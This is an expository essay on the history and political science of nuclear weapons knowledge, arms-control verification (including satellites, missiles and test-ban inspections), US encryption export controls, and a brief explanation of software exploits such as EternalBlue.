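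*Reading Response* (Loukissas, 2006) quotes MacKenzie asking whether there is any "sphere of the technical that is genuinely insulated from politics". He noticed that people's confidence in missile accuracy figures depended on how closely they worked on the missiles and whether they supported them. Those who built guidance systems knew their weaknesses, and opponents, such as officers who preferred bombers, doubted them for other reasons. Managers and officials who were committed to a missile but did not measure its accuracy tended to be the most certain. Warheads did land close to their aim points on the test range, but the kill probabilities used in arguments about a first strike are estimates of events that nobody has observed.

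### Skill that documents do not carry

*Inventing Accuracy* examines why a government got one weapon rather than another. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) examines whether a government can get a weapon at all just because others have worked out how to build it. MacKenzie and Spinardi distinguish explicit knowledge, which people can write down and copy, from tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and personal contact. Cycling, for example, depends on tacit knowledge, since most cyclists learned by practice and could not explain how they stay upright. Written knowledge survives as long as someone keeps the documents, but a skill that nobody practises can die out, and later generations would then have to develop it again by trial and error.

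The wartime laboratory at Los Alamos is their first piece of evidence. The basic idea of an atomic bomb was in place by early 1943, and the physicists expected the rest to be straightforward once they had the uranium or plutonium. Oppenheimer thought in 1942 that three experienced theorists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plans were for a laboratory of about 40 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000. Part of the growth came from a decision to purify plutonium there, but much came from practical difficulties that theory had not revealed. The worst was implosion, in which conventional explosives squeeze a plutonium core from all sides at once. The staff had to learn how to cast the explosives without cracks or bubbles and how to set them off almost simultaneously.

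This shows that physics alone was not enough in 1943, but the missing knowledge might have been ordinary engineering that somebody could later write down. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi therefore interviewed nearly fifty current and retired staff of the American weapons laboratories. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they said the programs left out important physics. They considered a prediction within 25 per cent of a bomb's measured explosive power pretty good. Experienced designers had to judge which results to trust, and a newcomer with a suitable physics background needed about five years to become useful. One designer had tried to write a classified textbook of weapon design and found that he could not. Manufacturing also needed judgement. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, handled 150 to 200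 queries a month for each weapon system about parts with small scratches or other defects.

Many of the interviewees opposed a ban on nuclear testing, which gave them a reason to claim that only practised experts can keep weapons working. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that the few laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny the role of tacit knowledge. A more serious limitation is that nearly all the interviewees worked on compact, highly refined weapons, in which a small fault could make the whole device fail. A state that wants a first bomb can build a larger one that is less sensitive to small faults.

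### Countries that had to learn again

The dates MacKenzie and Spinardi collected do not show that later nuclear weapons programmes were much easier than the first. Later programmes should have been much easier if written knowledge were sufficient.

| Country | Work began | First test | Help with weapon design |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | No earlier programme to learn from |
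| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | A detailed description from a spy |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | Staff who had worked at Los Alamos |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | No known attempt to copy a design |
| China | about 1955 | 1964 | Soviet training, but little on weapons |
| India | about 1964 | 1974 | Unclear |

The Soviet Union had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the implosion bomb dropped on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design work, decided to copy it as the safest course. Officials questioned his request for 70 people, but he eventually needed many times that number. He later said that his staff had to repeat all the calculations and experiments.

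Britain had people with direct experience, and they compiled a working manual from memory. Yet none of them knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their explosive castings shrank unevenly, and the team filled the gaps with adhesive tape. Planners in 1944 had imagined an atomic research establishment with fewer than 400 staff, but by the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of them working on weapons.

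The length of these programmes is weaker evidence than it seems. Each country also had to produce its own uranium or plutonium, which took far more labour than designing a bomb, and none could match American spending. Britain departed from the Nagasaki design partly by choice, because it did not want a bomber to take off with a fully assembled bomb. Livermore's first two tests, in 1953, failed embarrassingly even though its staff could read the Los Alamos files, but they had deliberately tried something new. The most persuasive evidence is that capable teams in the Soviet Union and Britain repeated practical work they had hoped to avoid.

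Iraq is a test of whether a rich state can make up for a lack of know-how with money. From the 1970s its government bought furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs from Western companies, and its scientists searched the open literature thoroughly. By 1991 Iraq had at least five designs but no bomb. Part of the delay came from Israel's destruction in 1981 of a reactor that was a likely source of plutonium. But inspectors after the Gulf War also found a shortage of skilled people in both uranium production and weapon design, and one of them suggested that the Iraqi design could explode if it fell off a desk.

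### The Nth Country Experiment

The American government had already run an experiment on part of this question. In May 1964 Livermore asked two young physicists with no experience of nuclear weapons, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design one from unclassified publications. A third, Robert Selden, joined them the following March. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment, after the analysts' term for whichever state would get the bomb next. According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published declassified records of the project, the three could communicate with the supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

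They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work. Their device was too big for a missile but would have fitted in an aircraft or a truck, and a veteran designer told them that its yield would have been of the same order as that of the Hiroshima bomb. They had chosen implosion over the simpler method of firing one piece of uranium into another, partly because implosion was a more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers remarked that a real government might have preferred quick results.

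The experiment is strong evidence that a state without access to secrets can get a workable design on paper. But nobody built it, so the designers never had to cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, work that had occupied many people in the Soviet Union and Britain. Frank (1967), in *Summary Report of the Nth Country Experiment*, records that the three designers had help from senior laboratory staff, who answered their written requests in place of the technicians who would have carried out tests and some of the calculations in a real programme. But the designers could not explain and defend their ideas to colleagues, which Frank thought a serious loss. They also kept underestimating the work, much as the founders of Los Alamos had. Late in 1965 they expected to finish some essential calculations in a month or two, but completing the design took about another year.

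Frank told officials that not just any three physicists could have designed the bomb, since these were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also doubted that stolen blueprints would convey much understanding, as the National Security Archive notes. Dobson and his colleagues thought their atomic bomb was credible without a test, but saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without one. But the sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi suspect that tacit knowledge matters less in the step from atomic to hydrogen bomb, because three of the four countries that followed the United States made that step faster than it did.

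### What uninvention would require

MacKenzie and Spinardi imagine a break of perhaps two generations in the design and production of nuclear weapons, after which a state would have to reinvent much of the craft even if it had kept the documents. They do not claim that the world could simply forget the bomb, and they give three reasons for caution. Everyone would still know that a bomb is possible, which the scientists of 1942 did not. Nuclear power stations and makers of conventional explosives would preserve some of the relevant skills. And a government or terrorist group that could buy the nuclear material might find a crude design that needed less skill than any known programme has used. Theodore Taylor, a former Los Alamos designer, argued in the 1970s that this would be fairly easy, though he later signed a more cautious assessment.

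Their argument therefore holds only if each new maker must relearn the skill, because equipment, publications and hired experts cannot replace enough of it. It would fail for a product that anyone could copy whole, such as a file of model weights, since the makers' skill would travel with the copy. Nuclear weapons seem to meet this condition partly. The need to relearn has made programmes slower, larger and easier to detect, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China or India. Control of uranium and plutonium has been the more important barrier, and the two sociologists say that uninvention would depend on it. States would also have to lose interest in having the weapons.

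Skills can disappear even in a country that wants to keep them. The United States stopped testing for three years from 1958, and some of the older designers left. Interviewees recalled that confidence in the computer programs rose during the pause. Later tests showed that the programs had badly underestimated what ageing did to some weapons. In the 2000s the American laboratories found that they could no longer make a material, code-named Fogbank, for an existing warhead, because production had ended years before and the records were incomplete. Engineers discovered that the old process had depended on an impurity whose importance the original workers had not recognised. Recovering the process took years, even with old warheads to examine and a government willing to pay.

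## Missiles, satellites and the verification of arms treaties

Controls on uranium and plutonium, the main barrier to the spread of nuclear weapons, work only if outsiders can tell whether a plant is supplying power stations or weapons. Most arms treaties raise a similar problem, because nearly every military technology is dual use, meaning that it also has civilian uses. A government that agrees to limit its missiles or warships needs a way to verify that the other parties are complying, because they may be able to hide forbidden work behind permitted work. *Dual Use Deception* (2023), by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, makes the strongest modern case that the technology itself shapes which treaties are possible.

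Vaynman and Volpe object to treating dual use as a yes-or-no property, and replace it with two variables, distinguishability and integration. Armoured vehicles and enriched uranium both have civilian uses, but a treaty on one faces quite different problems from a treaty on the other.

### Detection and disclosure

Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use, and it has four attributes. The first is physical: a battleship has heavy guns and armour that no cargo ship carries, whereas some lethal biological agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses. The second is the path of development, since two products are harder to tell apart if they come out of the same equipment and factories. The third is doctrine and deployment, because armed forces may station and operate a machine in ways that civilians never would. The fourth is the speed of conversion,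 since rivals have longer to notice if a civilian machine takes a long time to turn into a weapon.

Integration is how widely the armed forces and the economy use a technology. It depends on pervasiveness, meaning the range and depth of those uses, and on marginal cost, since cheaper technologies spread more widely. Nuclear technology has enormous effects but low integration, because it is expensive and has few uses, mostly in isolated places.

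Low distinguishability makes cheating harder to detect, so states need closer monitoring, but high integration makes that monitoring more dangerous because inspectors learn about much more than the weapon in the treaty. Suppose two states ban armed drones and let inspectors into each other's civilian drone factories. The inspectors would learn how many military drones of every kind the country could build in a war, which factories to bomb or sabotage first, and perhaps how a company makes its best batteries. By contrast, an inspector at a uranium plant learns very little about the country's tanks.

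The two variables give four combinations. Vaynman and Volpe call the worst one the "dead zone" because a treaty there needs intrusive inspections that neither side can safely allow.

| Technology | Expected difficulty | Examples | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinguishable and niche | Little trouble with detection or disclosure | Long-range rockets after 1970, satellites before 1970 | Agreements with various kinds of monitoring |
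| Indistinguishable and niche | Cheating is hard to detect, but states can tolerate inspectors | Nuclear and chemical technology, long-range rockets before 1970 | Some agreements, some failures |
| Distinguishable and widely used | Inspectors would see too much, but states can often manage without them | Warships, aircraft, artillery | Many agreements, with few or restricted inspections |
| Indistinguishable and widely used (the dead zone) | Detection and disclosure are both severe problems | Satellites after 1970, modern biotechnology, drones, cyber weapons | Almost no agreements |

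### Twenty-four technologies

Vaynman and Volpe tried to include every technology that states have used as a weapon, or as a platform for one, in the modern era, whereas many studies of arms control pick a few cases. They listed 24 technologies and checked the list against the text of every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010. They split a technology's history where its attributes changed, which produced 29 episodes. For each episode, the researcher follows a codebook to define the technology, trace its development, score its distinguishability and integration as high or low, and record any attempt at a treaty.

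Vaynman and Volpe left out components, supporting equipment and means of production. Semiconductors and high-performance computers would both have scored as indistinguishable and highly integrated. Since no treaty limits them, including them would have made treaties in the dead zone look even rarer. But Vaynman and Volpe judged that states had never had much reason to want such treaties, so the lack of them would be weak evidence about verification. The exclusion was fair, although the same objection applies to motor vehicles, which they kept.

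Five episodes fall in the dead zone, and the only real agreement among them is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has serious verification problems. Sixteen involve technologies that are easy to recognise but widely used, and in these cases states tended to avoid or restrict inspections. The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 limited battleships without any inspections, since intelligence services could recognise a warship under construction. The 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe allowed inspections but limited when and where they could take place.

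Among niche technologies whose civilian and military uses are hard to distinguish, nuclear technology is the main success for arms control. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without the bomb promised not to acquire it and accepted international inspections of their civilian nuclear plants. West German officials worried in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear industrial secrets, but they did not mention any danger to the rest of their armed forces. The Acheson–Lilienthal committee had earlier proposed international ownership to deal with the same overlap between power stations and bombs, so the technology allowed at least two treaty designs.

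The scoring depends heavily on judgement. The codebook has no fixed weights for the attributes, so the researcher decides which ones matter most in each case. The researcher also considers whether people at the time worried about telling military from civilian versions apart, and such worries often appear in the records of the negotiations that the scores are supposed to explain. A prediction of "modest" prospects is also hard to refute. Vaynman and Volpe count both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a failed missile freeze in the 1960s as support for the same hypothesis. The better evidence comes from technologies that changed category while the rivals stayed the same, as rockets and satellites did in opposite directions around 1970.

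### How missiles came to look different from space rockets

Many early space rockets were modified missiles. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957 on a modified R-7, its first intercontinental missile, and the United States used modified Atlas missiles to put Mercury capsules into orbit. In December 1962 American intelligence analysts reported that they had identified the major facilities of the Soviet space programme, but that it shared its boosters and launch facilities with the missile programme. Finding a site therefore did not reveal what it was for.

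In January 1964 President Johnson proposed that the superpowers freeze their numbers of long- and medium-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. The American plan for verifying the freeze was very demanding. Each country would have to declare its factories for missiles and space boosters, report how many boosters it planned to build and what each was for, give notice of every launch, and let inspectors examine the rocket beforehand. Without such measures, a government could stockpile boosters for space exploration and later put warheads on them.

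The Soviet Union refused the inspections and the talks failed. Vaynman and Volpe put much of the blame on the resemblance between missiles and space rockets, but their appendix describes other obstacles. The Soviet Union was behind in missiles and expected to catch up, so a freeze would have kept it behind. American officials feared that inspections would expose details of their warheads and of the devices that helped warheads get past missile defences. They concluded privately that letting inspectors into the factories concerned would not be in the American interest, and there are signs that the United States would not have carried out its own proposal. The freeze might well have failed even if missiles and space rockets had looked nothing alike.

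Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Space rockets grew larger, mostly kept liquid fuel, and took days to prepare at well-known sites with elaborate launch towers. Missiles had to be ready at short notice and survive an attack, so both countries moved them into scattered concrete silos. Some later went onto mobile launchers, which neither country's space programme needed. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the Soviet missile force from the space programme. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979 limited long-range missiles while each side relied on its own satellites and other intelligence to verify compliance.

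Vaynman and Volpe accept that other changes also made an agreement more attractive. Satellite surveillance had improved, the Soviet Union had caught up in nuclear forces, and the Cuban missile crisis had given both governments a reason to manage the danger. But they argue that sharper photographs would not have helped much if missiles and space rockets had still looked the same. The two intelligence estimates support this argument. Analysts could already see the sites in 1962, and in 1971 they attributed their new confidence to differences in the rockets and launch facilities.

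This explains well how the superpowers managed without inspectors, but it doesn't explain as much about why they wanted the limits they chose, such as why the United States preferred to cap numbers rather than quality. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) argues that the Nixon administration combined the aims of disarmament, stability and advantage when it negotiated the 1972 treaty restricting missile defences. Being able to tell rockets apart made several agreements possible, and political aims influenced which one the two governments signed.

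### The failed talks on anti-satellite weapons

Early satellites were easier to identify than the rockets that carried them. Each satellite could do only a few things, and spy satellites tended to orbit over the poles, because the Earth's rotation brought a new strip of territory into view on each pass. In 1969 an American analyst wrote that anyone who knew the signs could usually work out what type of spacecraft the Soviet Union had launched.

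The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verification. American officials expected to detect any deployment large enough to matter. They also thought cheating would have little appeal, since ballistic missiles were a cheaper and more effective way to deliver a warhead. They did not want to demand inspections of Soviet launches, in case the Soviet Union asked to inspect American spy satellites in return.

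During the 1970s, spacecraft became able to manoeuvre and dock with one another. A craft that can reach a satellite to repair it can also disable it. Satellites were also becoming part of ordinary military operations, such as navigation and targeting, and of civilian industries such as shipping. By Vaynman and Volpe's measures, space technology had moved into the dead zone.

In 1978 the Carter administration opened talks with the Soviet Union on banning anti-satellite weapons, although its own officials expected verification to be extremely difficult. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked for the ban to cover the American Space Shuttle, which had not yet flown in space. The Americans replied that they would never use the shuttle as a weapon, but they struggled to find a way for the Soviet Union to verify this. The Americans also suspected that Soviet satellites might conceal weapons. Bad relations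 alone cannot explain the failure of the talks, because they had stalled well before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the same two governments had signed the SALT II treaty that June. The comparison is imperfect, since SALT II followed more than six years of bargaining and the satellite talks lasted only about one.

The Reagan administration rejected new Soviet proposals in the early 1980s. In a 1984 report to Congress, it argued that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban on anti-satellite weapons, because spacecraft built for other purposes could attack satellites, and that giving Soviet inspectors access to American space systems could create an unacceptable risk. This is almost exactly the combination of problems that the theory predicts. But the administration was also defending its policy. It wanted an anti-satellite weapon, which the United States successfully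 tested the following year, so it had a reason to stress how hard a ban would be to verify. Another round of talks failed in the late 1980s, even as the superpowers agreed on elaborate inspections for the 1987 treaty that eliminated their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles.

States did manage to restrict some conduct in the dead zone. The SALT and START treaties included a promise not to interfere with the other side's "national technical means of verification", which many people interpret as a ban on attacking spy satellites. The promise restricts what a state does to satellites rather than which weapons it owns. Vaynman and Volpe recommend rules on conduct where states cannot verify limits on possession, though they acknowledge that a violation may be discovered only after the damage is done.

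### How much of this is technology?

Vaynman and Volpe say that they "do not claim technology has a determinative effect on cooperation". They want to isolate its influence with other things equal, and they accept that the balance of power and domestic politics matter too. They use stronger language about the dead zone, calling the information problems there "insurmountable", and they predict that attempts to control military AI will fail for the same reasons.

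The rocket case also raises a question about what they are measuring. Their appendix says that the "main drivers" of the change in 1970 were differences in deployment and launch patterns, while the underlying science and engineering remained similar. Deployment is one of the four attributes of distinguishability, and states decide how to deploy their weapons. Rockets therefore became easier to regulate in large part because of decisions by the two governments that later signed the treaties.

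Other countries have made choices that blur the line between space rockets and missiles. China and Iran have launched satellites from mobile launchers. India and Israel used solid-fuel motors from their space programmes to develop long-range missiles, and Iran tested a solid-fuel satellite rocket in 2022. Evidently, the same physics allows a country to make its space and missile programmes easy or hard to tell apart. How closely nuclear missiles are integrated with other forces also depends partly on choice. The United States and Russia keep their long-range nuclear missiles under separate commands from their conventional forces, while some analysts worry that China mixes some of its nuclear and conventional forces, which would make an inspection more revealing.

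Technical pressure influenced these decisions, since missiles had to survive a first strike. Silos were not built to help diplomats, but they were already there when the SALT talks began, and negotiators could treat them as a fact about the weapon. Earlier decisions can make a treaty easier by accident, but a government could also try to do this on purpose, by building or stationing a weapon so that nobody would confuse it with civilian equipment. That would cost money and might make the weapon worse, but it is an option that is easy to overlook when a technology is simply labeled "dual use".

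### Why a state refuses inspectors

The disclosure half of the theory builds on *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019), which addresses why rivals run expensive arms races when both could often do better by agreeing to stop. The usual explanation is fear of secret cheating, but Coe and Vaynman reply that a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect it, so they ask why states refuse. They argue that an agreement must be transparent enough to reveal cheating and secure enough that monitoring does not leave the inspected state vulnerable, and that sometimes no level of access meets both requirements.

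They express this in a model in which state A monitors and state B may arm. In each period B can pay a cost *k* to try to build new weapons, and it succeeds with probability λ. If B tries and fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ. Leaving out a factor for the lower value of future benefits, an agreement without inspections can hold only if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λG − k

S is what the agreement saves by avoiding an arms race or war, and A can use it to reward B for complying. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, since A finds out either when the weapons appear or when its intelligence discovers the attempt, and the right-hand side is B's temptation to cheat.

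With invented values of 10 per cent for λ, 10 for S, 50 for G and 1 for *k*, the temptation is worth 4. If A's intelligence catches one failed attempt in ten, the expected loss is 1.9 and B cheats. If it catches four in ten, the loss is 4.6 and the agreement can hold. Inspections are one way to raise τ, but A may also learn from them where B's forces are weak. If A learns enough, it could do better by breaking the agreement and exploiting those weaknesses, so B keeps the inspectors out.

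Coe and Vaynman apply the argument to three periods that together include almost 40 per cent of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure that Germany remained weaker, while Britain feared that inspections would expose its own military weaknesses. After the Gulf War, on their account, Iraq had no weapons programme left to hide but still obstructed the most intrusive inspectors, because it believed the United States would use the information to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The limits agreed by the Cold War superpowers mostly covered weapons they could monitor from outside.

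The Iraqi case shows that the danger of disclosure depends on politics as well as technology. A visit to the same laboratory is much more threatening if the inspectors' governments want to remove the host's ruler. Power also affects which inspections a state accepts. After its defeat in 1918, Germany had little choice but to let Allied inspectors make surprise visits to its factories, many of which could produce both civilian and military goods.

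### Three inspections or seven

The negotiations over a nuclear test ban show how much can remain in dispute even after both sides accept some inspections. A network of seismometers can detect many underground explosions from far away, but in the early 1960s it could not always distinguish an explosion from an earthquake. The United States therefore wanted inspectors to visit suspicious sites, and in early 1963 it asked for seven visits a year. The Soviet Union offered three. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, writes that both numbers were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and that neither came from a technical expert.

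American officials did not always describe it that way. In a paper put online by the advocacy group ICAAD, the Eisenhower administration insisted that any quota of inspections must rest on "scientific facts and detection capabilities" and rejected a "purely political decision". In the 1963 talks, according to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22*, the American side still spoke of a "scientific, as well as political, necessity" for inspections and said the number should be one in which all parties had confidence.

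Both sides changed the number of inspections they proposed. According to a chronology in Time magazine, the United States suggested 20 in 1960 and was asking for seven by February 1963. The Soviet Union offered three in 1960, withdrew the offer in 1961, saying that the West wanted to send in "NATO spies", and later returned to two or three. Improvements in seismology may explain some of the American reduction. The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, reported in March 1963 that these advances made the American insistence on inspections look unwarranted, although Washington said that the Soviet Union could still conceal underground tests below five kilotons. But according to a State Department summary of the records, Kennedy's own officials disagreed about how many inspections they needed. In April the department told its ambassador in Moscow to deny, if anyone asked, that the United States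 had ever meant to suggest it would accept two to four.

Suppose, for illustration, that seismic instruments record 50 unexplained events a year and inspectors choose sites at random. With seven visits, a single secret test has a 14 per cent chance of attracting one; with three visits, the chance is 6 per cent. If a state carries out five secret tests, the chance of a visit to at least one is about 55 per cent with seven visits and 28 per cent with three. Real inspectors would do better by choosing the most suspicious events, or worse if they arrived and found nothing. Scientists could estimate all these chances, but a president could not learn from their instruments whether a 28 per cent risk of exposure would deter Khrushchev, or how much harm five small secret tests would do.

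The governments also disagreed about inspection procedures and the wording of the treaty, so compromising on five inspections might not have been enough. In July 1963 Khrushchev signalled that he would accept a ban that left out underground tests. Negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July, and the three governments signed the treaty 21 days later, according to ADST (2016), an American association that records diplomats' memories. The treaty banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which each side could monitor from outside the other's territory. The theory of verification explains this outcome well, because the treaty still allowed underground tests, the only ones that required inspectors.

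Coe and Vaynman's argument explains the failure to agree on the number of inspections much less well. The Soviet fear of spies is consistent with it, but a government prepared to admit three teams of inspectors a year had already accepted some espionage, and it is not obvious that four more teams would have made the espionage intolerable.

### What counts as adequate

Nancy Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification* (1999), studied the test-ban negotiations from Eisenhower to Clinton. She found that the dominant assumptions about verification in American policy shaped the domestic debate in ways that hindered stable agreement on significant limits. Governments had to build coalitions of people who wanted different things from a treaty, and the standard of verification was part of the bargain. Gallagher was not a neutral observer, since she later led the Clinton administration's task force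 on the comprehensive test ban, according to the University of Maryland.

Daley uses her history to argue that "adequate" verification is a political judgement within technical limits. Instruments cannot detect everything, evasion costs money, and false alarms occur at rates that scientists can measure. One way to hide a test is to explode the bomb in a large underground cavity, which weakens the seismic signal. How useful this was to a cheat depended on the geology, the difficulty of digging the cavity and the other traces the work would leave. Opponents of a test ban assumed that all of these factors would favour the cheat and argued that any remaining risk was too much. Supporters stressed the difficulties and the consequences of getting caught.

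Coe and Vaynman reply to this line of research that domestic politics is troublesome "only because" the trade-off between transparency and security is usually severe. They argue that if a state could safely open itself to inspection, it could satisfy even the other side's hawks. This is plausible in many cases, but it assumes that some amount of monitoring would be enough for the hawks. An opponent who dislikes the treaty for other reasons can always demand more. Both governments must also want an agreement in the first place, and Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that enforcement becomes a serious issue only once they do. Vaynman has since given politics a larger role in her explanation. According to the New Books Network's summary, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by changes of leadership or social unrest can make arms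 control possible.

Scientists can sometimes narrow the dispute before politicians take it up. An international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing monitoring methods, and the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 adopted many of the group's ideas. By then the instruments were far better than those of 1963, and the treaty provided for on-site inspections without a fixed annual quota. The United States Senate rejected the treaty in 1999, after opponents again argued that nobody could verify it adequately.

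## Encryption and cyber weapons

No instrument can detect a computer program crossing a border the way a seismometer can detect an underground nuclear test on another continent. Governments have tried to control programs anyway. For decades the United States restricted exports of encryption, which scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. More recently, a group of states has tried to restrict sales of tools for breaking into computers. Both attempts test the claim that nobody can control software because anyone can copy it.

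### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all customers for serious encryption equipment were governments. The State Department classed all of it as munitions, so exporters needed a licence for each sale and had to name the final customer. Approval could take months. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, add that officials could refuse a licence even if the customer could easily buy the same thing elsewhere. Their history is not neutral, since Whitfield Diffie helped to invent modern civilian cryptography and both worked for Sun Microsystems, whose industry was fighting the rules.

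In the 1970s Diffie and other academics published public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first agreeing on a secret key. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, tried to slow such research. An NSA employee warned an engineers' association that a talk by Stanford researchers could break the export laws, according to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996). The researchers consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk. The NSA also hoped that an expert committee would recommend legal limits on publication, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the NSA.

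Control of products worked much better. American computer companies dominated the world market and typically made more than half their sales abroad. They had to design security into a system from the start, and making a separate, weaker version for foreigners cost money and made it obvious to those customers that theirs was inferior. Many companies therefore sold weak encryption to everyone or left it out. The export rules limited what Americans could buy, even though Congress never restricted encryption at home.

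The work of breaking a well-designed cipher depends on the length of its key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number an eavesdropper may have to try. In 1992 the NSA, the Commerce Department and the software company RSA Data Security agreed on quick export approval for keys of up to 40 bits, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could break a 40-bit key in a month or so. At that speed, a 56-bit key, the length used in the government's own Data Encryption Standard, would take about 5,500 years, and a 128-bit key more than 10²⁵ years. Encrypting with the longer keys takes the user almost no extra effort.

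The 40-bit limit satisfied neither companies nor the NSA. It gave companies a month of protection, which was too little for their product plans. The NSA's equipment had to select messages to record within a fraction of a second, so even weak encryption would have been a serious obstacle if a few per cent of the world's traffic had used it. Officials could not separate civilian from military ciphers by strength, as they had hoped, because a cipher that protects a billion-dollar bank transfer will also protect a general's orders.

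### PGP, Clipper and Bernstein

In 1991 the American programmer Philip Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a free program for encrypting email with keys far longer than the export rules allowed. Copies soon appeared abroad. A federal grand jury investigated and dropped the case without explanation. Meanwhile, MIT Press published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the book but maintained that the same text in electronic form needed a licence. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages of a later version and rebuilt the program without breaking American law.

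The Clinton administration also tried to make encryption acceptable to the police. In 1993 it proposed the Clipper chip, which used 80-bit keys but included a way for the government to decrypt communications. Two federal agencies would each hold half of every chip's key and release the halves for an authorised wiretap. The government adopted the design as a voluntary standard in 1994, but few people bought it. From 1997 the government allowed companies to export 56-bit products if they promised to develop systems for recovering the keys. It dropped that condition in September 1998. Two months earlier the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil-liberties group, had broken a 56-bit key in under three days with a machine that cost less than $250,000, and many customers already wanted 128-bit keys.

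Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher he had created online. He sued the government in February 1995, arguing that the licensing rules violated his right to free speech, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled two to one that the rules were an invalid prior restraint on speech, as Barnes Richardson's *Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals Finds That the Export Administration Regulations* (2003) records. The court then withdrew its opinion so that more judges could rehear the case. The government changed the rules before the rehearing, and the Supreme Court never considered the question.

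### Why the government gave way

Under the rules of January 2000, key length was no longer the main test. Companies could export most retail products after a single government review, and people who published open-source code only had to notify the Commerce Department. The government kept tighter control over sales to foreign governments and over equipment for large communications networks, which were the NSA's main targets.

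Copying is only part of the explanation. PGP had been available abroad for more than eight years by then, and the controls had stayed in place. A foreign spy or a careful criminal could easily get strong encryption, but most people used whatever came with their browser or email program, and the companies that made those programs obeyed the law. Open-source software weakened the controls in the late 1990s because foreign programmers could add encryption to an American operating system that had been exported without it.

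Industry had a more immediate effect. A bill to relax the controls had passed five committees of the House of Representatives in 1999 and was on its way to a vote when Vice President Al Gore announced the new policy that September. Gore was running for president and wanted Silicon Valley's support. By acting first, the administration also kept its power to regulate, which the bill would have reduced. The armed forces also wanted a change, because they hoped to save money by buying commercial software and needed it to be secure. The Bernstein case meant that the government also risked losing control over source code altogether.

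Foreign competition mattered too, though for a while the United States seemed to contain it. In 1998 it persuaded the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 33 countries that coordinate their export controls, to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. Then a report for the European Parliament described Echelon, an American-led network that intercepted commercial communications. Many Europeans suspected commercial espionage, and their governments became much more interested in strong encryption. In June 2000 the European Union ended controls on encryption exports among its members and to close partners, and Washington adopted similar rules the following month.

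Copying limited what the controls could achieve, but Congress, an election and European policy explain the timing better than copying does. Before 2000, Denmark had no controls on encryption while France restricted it even at home, so countries could set very different policies for the same mathematics.

Diffie and Landau, who opposed the export controls, concede that the controls worked for forty of their fifty years. They may overstate the controls' effect, since in 2005 they still thought that only a minuscule share of the world's communications was protected by encryption, and they blamed this partly on the cost and difficulty of building encryption into networks. The controls also did lasting damage. In 2015 researchers discovered that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using weak keys left over from the export versions.

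The intelligence agencies had other ways to get information. They could learn a good deal from who was calling whom and from where, and a 1994 law had required telephone companies to make their networks capable of being wiretapped. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption. Neither the Bush administration nor other members of Congress joined him, and he dropped the idea within weeks.

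### What an exploit is

Unlike encryption, which protects information, an exploit is a program or piece of data that gets past protection by taking advantage of a mistake in software. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability if it lets an outsider make a computer do something its owner did not intend. A zero-day exploit uses a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about. Attackers usually combine an exploit with a payload, the code that then steals files, spies on the user or destroys data.

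The NSA's EternalBlue exploited a vulnerability in the part of Microsoft Windows that shares files and printers over a network. It sent malformed messages that made Windows write data into memory where it did not belong. The attacker could then run any code on the machine without anyone clicking a link or typing a password.

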